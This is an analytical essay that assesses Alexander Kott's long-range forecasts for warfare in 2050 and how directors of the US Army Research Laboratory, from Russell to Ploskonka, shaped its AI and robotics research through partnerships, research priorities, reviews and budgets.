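Kott and Perconti concluded that long-term forecasts can be accurate enough to guide research spending. That conclusion is convenient for the leaders of a laboratory that depends on long-term research, and some features of the study weaken it. The list of forecasts includes easy ones, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. It also includes contradictory ones. One forecaster expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another expected none on any ground or air platform, and two forecasts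 about laser weapons conflict in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely true, which limited the score for weapons against visible targets regardless of the forecasters' skill.

Kott and Perconti contrasted their result with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 per cent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Fye's team required an event to happen near the predicted year, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. They thought the most serious limitation of their own study was that it did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them.

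Most of the assessors gave full marks to the prediction that a robotic vehicle would serve as a scout, because such vehicles existed. Kott's own prediction, that intelligent machines would be everywhere, is much harder to meet.

### The forecasts for 2050

Kott's work on 2050 began in March 2015 with a workshop of more than 30 scientists, officers and futurists. He was the lead author of its report, *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015). Two ARL publications under his name followed in 2018, *Potential science and technology game changers for the ground warfare of 2050* and *Ground warfare in 2050*. Events up to 2026 can show only whether the world is moving in the direction he and his colleagues expected.

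Some of the predictions are too vague to check. Kott, Alberts and Wang (2015) wrote in *War of 2050* that information would become the decisive domain of warfare. Kott and Perconti later excluded a forecast of the "growing role of information" as too vague to assess.

The workshop made a clearer prediction about robots, that they would "greatly outnumber human fighters", as *Super Humans and Killer Robots* (Gady, 2015) quoted from the report. This has partly happened in Ukraine, where both armies have used cheap drones in enormous numbers, which also supports Kott's preference for many small machines. But human pilots steer most of those drones, so autonomy has lagged behind numbers. According to Kott and colleagues, the workshop's main conclusion was that managing swarms of robots would be a critical challenge and would require new methods of command, a problem that an army with one pilot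 for each drone has not yet had to solve.

Kott's *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army Networks* (2018) predicts that by 2035 to 2050 the deadliness of the battlefield will make it necessary to use off-road robots widely to carry soldiers, supplies and weapons. In 2018 such vehicles mostly moved slowly under remote control or followed a leader on rough roads. In February 2026 The Washington Times reported that the Army was investing heavily in robots to go ahead of soldiers in the most dangerous situations. The newspaper also reported that parts of three divisions and an engineer brigade were testing the idea, and that an uncrewed vehicle from Overland AI had cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration. This is progress towards Kott's forecast, which has at least nine years left, but the demonstration does not show that a vehicle can cross broken ground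 at the tens of kilometres per hour he said the Army needed.

His expectations about how the machines would behave have held up less well. In 2017, Kott and Alberts expected intelligent machines to handle information rigorously and without bias, but to have difficulty explaining themselves and to need formal, exact instructions that people would find infuriating to write. Large language models, by contrast, accept loosely worded requests and explain themselves fluently, but they also state falsehoods with confidence, and their explanations may not reflect how they reached an answer. A commander who planned around the 2017 predictions would trust such a model with some of the wrong tasks.

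Kott was still working on the problem of surprise after he left office as chief scientist. On 28 April 2026 he gave an online talk to an Army audience, recorded by Santaspirt (2026) in *Army Mad Scientist Speaker Series, "Next-Gen Technology and the Army's Transformation"*. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the talk was about how the Army could prepare for "black swan" technologies, disruptive ones that few people see coming, and how its scientists, futurists and reformers could work together better. He and Perconti had been unable to count such technologies in 2018.

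## How the directors' priorities shaped AI research

Only a director could assign ARL staff to work on the machines Kott thought the Army would need. Five people have run ARL since 2013, and in public they talked mostly about how to organise research. Judging their influence on AI requires comparing ARL's work before and after they arrived, and identifying who else was pushing for the same things.

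### Russell and Open Campus

Thomas Russell, who joined the Pentagon's research system as a chemist in 1990, thought that military laboratories had closed themselves off. Matthews's magazine profile *Contact Sport* describes how far the system had drifted from the ideas of Vannevar Bush, who organised American science during the Second World War and wanted military and civilian researchers to work closely together. The laboratories had grown insular, and security measures after the attacks of September 2001 isolated them further. Russell called research "a contact sport", meaning that it goes best when people form partnerships out of mutual interest and trust.

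Russell's remedy was Open Campus, which he began in 2014. Visiting researchers could use ARL's equipment and test ranges, and ARL wanted 10 to 15 per cent of its own research staff to work at partner institutions. People of any nationality could apply. In *Army Science and Technology* (2017), slides from his later Pentagon job, Russell listed China and Iran among the 20 countries that foreign collaborators came from. The scheme offered no grants. "It's not about ARL's money. It's about other people's money," said Philip Perconti, who then ran ARL's sensors directorate. A university team with an ARL partner might have a better chance of a grant from another agency.

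Russell did not present ARL's partnerships or Open Campus as a way to get better at AI. On a visit to Georgia Tech in October 2015, he said as director that partnerships would help ARL with "some very tough research challenges", according to Georgia Tech (2015), but he did not name any. The breakthrough he credited to Open Campus in Matthews's profile was a safer lithium-ion battery that uses water. His only remark there about autonomy was that he wanted basic researchers to think many years ahead, "beyond autonomous systems". He apparently thought ARL was already dealing with autonomy.

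ARL's strategy at the time divided its work into eight "campaigns": basic research by outsiders, computational sciences, materials, manoeuvre, information sciences, lethality and protection, human sciences, and assessment and analysis. Russell referred to the campaigns at Georgia Tech, so they date from his time as director. AI had no campaign of its own and could have fitted under at least four.

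In the 1990s, John Lyons's Federated Laboratory had already exchanged a larger share of ARL's researchers than Open Campus aimed for. Russell exchanged staff with many more partners. Cooperative research agreements let a federal laboratory share people, facilities and inventions with a company or university. ARL had 14 of them before Open Campus, and at least 300 signed or in preparation by the time of Matthews's profile, after Russell had moved to the Pentagon.

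More partners probably helped ARL's AI research, because universities and companies employed most of the experts. ARL has since used the same kind of agreement for AI. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army's fundamental research lab partnering with industry to advance AI*, a researcher described working with the company Greystones Group to add AI agents to a toolkit for military experiments. But ARL's largest joint programmes on autonomy were older than Open Campus. McNally (2017), in *Army completes autonomous micro-robotics research program*, reported the end of a nearly ten-year alliance on tiny flying and crawling robots. A ten-year alliance on ground robots held its closing demonstration in October 2019, according to the U.S. Army's *Army plans tech demos for ground combat vehicles at October event*. Both must have started under John Miller, so Russell inherited the partnerships that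 mattered most for robotics.

### Perconti and the Essential Research Areas

AI was one of ARL's named priorities by September 2016. Acting director Perconti (2016) listed nine Essential Research Areas in *The United States Army Research Laboratory's Role in Advancing Science and Technology*, his official written testimony to a House subcommittee on 28 September. Human-agent teaming came first, and AI and machine learning second. He named AI but did not discuss it further. He added that the nine areas did not cover all of ARL's research and were not meant to.

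Perconti tied the nine areas to the needs of the Army of 2050 and to the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy. The Pentagon had launched that strategy in 2014 to regain a technological lead over China and Russia, and its advocates put AI and human-machine teaming at the centre. The first two entries on ARL's list matched what the Pentagon's leaders already wanted, and Perconti, an acting director five months into the job, was unlikely to leave them out. He said the strategy behind the list came from a review of ARL's whole mission but didn't say who had led the review, so Russell may deserve as much credit for the list as Perconti.

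The testimony gives more detail about partnerships, although some of its arithmetic is wrong. Perconti said that agreements with universities and companies had "doubled" in a year from 60 to over 180, although by his figures they had tripled. He used the same word for the growth in Open Campus participants from over 200 to more than 500, which is about two and a half times as many. The agreements had brought in over $23 million from partners, about 1 per cent of the annual revenue that Georgia Tech reported for ARL the year before. Open Campus gave ARL access to people and ideas, but it could not have paid for a large AI programme.

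Six months later, the Army Research Laboratory stated in its *ARL Robotics Overview* (2017) that its robotics research aimed to team intelligent systems with humans. The robots were to range from micro-systems to combat vehicles and from single machines to swarms. This aim matches the 2016 priorities, but the ground-robot alliance had already been working towards mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, so in this case the new priority may have been a new name for existing work.

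Perconti said much more about the subject on 15 April 2019, when he spoke as director at an optics and sensors conference in Baltimore. According to Burkhart (2019), in *DCS 2019*, he argued that many new "War Things", not yet imagined, might be the best way to avoid another war. Perconti also borrowed Kott's idea of an "Internet of Battlefield Things" to explain ARL's direction. This borrowing is the clearest sign that the chief scientist's ideas reached the director, who set the research agenda.

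Perconti picked out two technical problems. Networks would have to recognise attacks on their machine learning in places the Army did not control, and they would have to keep working as bandwidth fell. He asked whether engineers could split an algorithm so that a device sends back only the minimum needed for a decision. For example, a roadside camera could run the first stages of an image-recognition program and send a few numbers, instead of video, to a computer elsewhere that would run the rest. Running more of the program on the camera reduces the data it has to send but uses more battery power.

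He ended with what he called a "shameless plug" to the professors and graduate students in the audience for AI funding from the Army Research Office. Burkhart does not report how much funding was available.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed ARL in *Crosscutting Recommendations and Exceptional Accomplishments*, soon after the laboratory moved to Army Futures Command. The reviewers found AI and machine learning throughout the laboratory but thought each effort kept too narrowly to its own technical specialty. They urged ARL to choose a set of fundamental questions that could guide the research for a long time. They wanted it to address issues such as AI that runs on limited resources and the trustworthiness and security of AI systems more broadly.

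Kott had published very similar questions in 2018. If the reviewers were right, ARL had not yet organised its research around them, even with the director's support. However, the reviewers judged only the projects that ARL chose to present, and some of those did fit the questions. One team was designing chips that could run a neural network without connecting to a larger computer, and hoped to cut the computation needed by a factor of ten. Another was teaching machines by having them imitate people, which the reviewers noted would suit an organisation with so many instructors. The reviewers were less confident about software, and advised ARL to join the code-sharing site GitHub if it had not already done so.

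### Baker and the research programmes

Patrick Baker's stated aim was to "operationalize science" by turning research into something soldiers could use. *U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command Army Research Laboratory Overview* (Ploskonka, 2024) describes how ARL was organised for this under Baker. ARL's own scientists and the office that funds universities worked on the same eleven competencies, so each subject had both an in-house and an outside programme. Ten Essential Research Programs spanned the competencies. Ploskonka's slides date from before she led ARL.

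Most of the ten programmes resemble priorities from 2016:

| Essential Research Area, 2016 | Closest programme by title, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human-agent teaming | Human-Autonomy Teaming |
| AI and machine learning | AI for Maneuver and Mobility |
| Cyber and electromagnetic technologies | Foundational Research for Electronic Warfare in Multi-Domain Operations |
| Distributed and cooperative engagement | Long Range Distributed and Collaborative Engagements |
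| Tactical unit energy independence | Versatile Tactical Power and Propulsion |
| Manufacturing at the point of need | Science of Additive Manufacturing for Modular Munitions |
| Physics of failure in materials | Physics of Soldier Protection |
| Accelerated learning for soldiers | None |
| Discovery | None |

The other three programmes covered quantum navigation and timing, synthetic biology and "emerging overmatch technologies". Baker therefore kept most of what he inherited, but the AI programme narrowed from AI in general to helping vehicles cross difficult ground, which fits his wish for practical results. Ploskonka did not date the change, so it may have begun before Baker arrived. General AI research continued, much of it in the military information sciences competency.

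ARL made a more visible commitment in 2021, when it opened the Robotics Research Collaboration Campus at Graces Quarters, a former munitions testing site in Maryland. *Unmanned, unmatched*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the campus as a place for research on autonomous systems, AI and robotics. A permanent test site takes land, money and staff, so it is better evidence of a priority than a speech. But it does not show whether Baker, his predecessor or someone higher up first wanted the campus.

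Baker's own role in the AI work is unclear. In his farewell remarks of September 2025, as reported by the Army Research Laboratory, he talked about mentors, teamwork and defeating Soviet armoured vehicles, and told his colleagues that "everything is changing", but he did not talk about AI.

An outside panel examined military information sciences at Aberdeen Proving Ground on 6–8 September 2023. The National Academies' *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) was much more positive about ARL's choice of questions than the earlier review. The panel called problems such as learning from untrustworthy data and combining different kinds of sensor "on target". It commended ARL for studying where large language models fail on Army subjects, such as training manuals for which little related text exists. The two reviews are not directly comparable because the earlier one looked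 for common questions across the whole laboratory, while this panel judged a single competency.

The panel was less happy with some of the in-house work, which it thought risked becoming outdated because researchers kept using older methods. The most advanced results often came from the university partners. This criticism may be slightly too harsh, because in a couple of cases panel members knew of newer work that ARL's presentations had left out, including some by the presenters themselves.

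ARL's theoretical work was also more advanced than its experiments. Its researchers simulated large groups of robots, but their physical demonstrations of teamwork used two. Tests with two robots can reveal few of the failures that might appear in a force as large as the one Kott imagined. The National Academies recommended field trials with more robots and more people. They found that demonstrations in which people talked to robots relied on simplified simulations and assumed the robots had abilities that those at Graces Quarters lacked. They also wanted some of the work on interpreting radio signals with machine learning to use more real-world data for training and testing. They suggested that ARL store such data for others to use and develop measures of how far to trust it.

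The panel also called the ability of machines to explain their behavior "understudied" at ARL. For example, it wanted a vehicle that had been out of contact to be able to report why it went silent. Without such explanations, the human approval that Kott wanted for destructive actions would be less meaningful.

Of the panel's complaints, the one about "silos" reflects most on Baker's organisation. One group planned missions and another planned how robots should move, but the two had little connection. The Essential Research Programs were supposed to connect different competencies, yet these two groups worked within the same competency. ARL's conversational robots of April 2025 did bring it closer to what the panel wanted, at least on language, though the researchers may have planned them before the panel's visit.

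### The acting directors

In November 2025, Eric Moore said that ARL had invested in AI decades before the world adapted to it. This is partly true. The alliance on tiny robots began in about 2007 and the one on ground robots in about 2009, so both were less than two decades old when he spoke. The robotics research at one of ARL's parent laboratories, before 1992, is early enough if robotics counts as AI. But universities and companies were also doing AI research decades ago, so this doesn't put ARL ahead of everyone else. Moore was comparing ARL's research with the public's use of AI, and public use of a technology nearly always comes after the research.

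Moore stayed less than nine months, too short to start a research programme and see results. The U.S. Army's *Army Research Laboratory Wins 2025 Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratory* cites ARL's progress in agentic AI (software that carries out tasks in several steps) among the reasons for an award from the Army's own acquisition office. Much of that work probably dates from Baker's time.

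In her first speech to the staff, on 17 June 2026, Ploskonka backed the Army Transformation Initiative, asked for faster decisions and fewer bureaucratic hurdles for scientists, and promised a new ARL strategy. She also said that innovation was happening at an unprecedented rate in industry, universities and allied countries, and that ARL had to stay connected to it. Russell had made the same argument for Open Campus, but with less urgency. ARL's account of the speech does not mention AI.

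AI work continued regardless. In July, the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"), an experimental AI system that helps officers plan operations and was being tested at Fort Irwin, California. The researchers must have begun work on the system before Ploskonka took over.

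On 27 August 2026, ARL demonstrated its robotics work at Graces Quarters. Vance (2026), in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, lists technology that lets soldiers direct autonomous teams of air and ground vehicles, along with swarms and target detection. These subjects closely follow the aims of the 2017 robotics briefing, which took place three directors earlier.

*Pa. Guard drone team participates in Robotics and Autonomy Showcase* (Rhen, 2026) describes one exhibit, a small drone with a robotic arm that two Pennsylvania National Guard soldiers designed so that troops could safely retrieve crashed drones. The drone won an Army innovation prize in February 2026. ARL's scientists then helped to improve its autonomous flight, raise the frame rate of its AI-assisted video, strengthen and lighten its landing legs, and simplify its wiring.

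The improved machine came six months after the prize, which is the kind of speed Ploskonka had asked for, but the work had started under Moore. It was also engineering help with an existing design rather than fundamental research. Nathan Shea, one of the soldiers, hoped the event would create enough demand to hand the project on for further development, so it evidently had no firm sponsor yet. Without trial results, a showcase can't establish how reliable the machines are.

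### Pressure from above, and money

The third offset was one of several outside pressures on ARL. Russell's slides of April 2017 list AI, autonomy and robotics among the priorities of the Army's chief of staff, its highest-ranking officer. Because the chief of staff and the Pentagon were both asking for AI, even a director with no interest in the subject would have found it hard to ignore.

The 2019 reorganisation also limited what a director could do. According to the earlier National Academies review, ARL lost its advanced technology development to other organisations when it moved to Futures Command, and was ordered to concentrate on foundational research. In advanced development, engineers turn a finding into a working prototype. Baker made practical use his aim soon after ARL had given up much of the work that leads to it. ARL needed other Army centres or companies to take its AI further,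 which helps explain why he and Ploskonka both emphasised partners. By contrast, Perconti and Matthews both trace Open Campus to Russell personally, and neither mentions an order from above.

Spending figures would be the best test of whether the directors' priorities changed AI research, but the available figures don't show AI spending separately. Burkhart gives ARL's 2019 budget as $1 billion, and AIAA's *Patrick J. Baker Director DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory*, a biography for a 2021 conference, puts it above that. Georgia Tech's figure of more than $2 billion for 2015 is revenue, which probably includes work that other agencies paid for. Russell's slides divide the Army's whole $2.4 billion science and technology budget for 2017 into eight portfolios, none of them for AI. Autonomy is one of five subjects sharing $429 million for basic research.

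The staff figures that Perconti gave Congress also don't separate out AI researchers. He said that ARL had 1,316 civilian scientists and engineers in 2015, and that it had gone from 48 postdoctoral researchers in 2014 to 150. Counting AI researchers would have been difficult because people in materials science and weapons research were using machine learning too. The figures show that ARL was growing when it made AI a priority, but they don't show that AI received a larger share of the staff.
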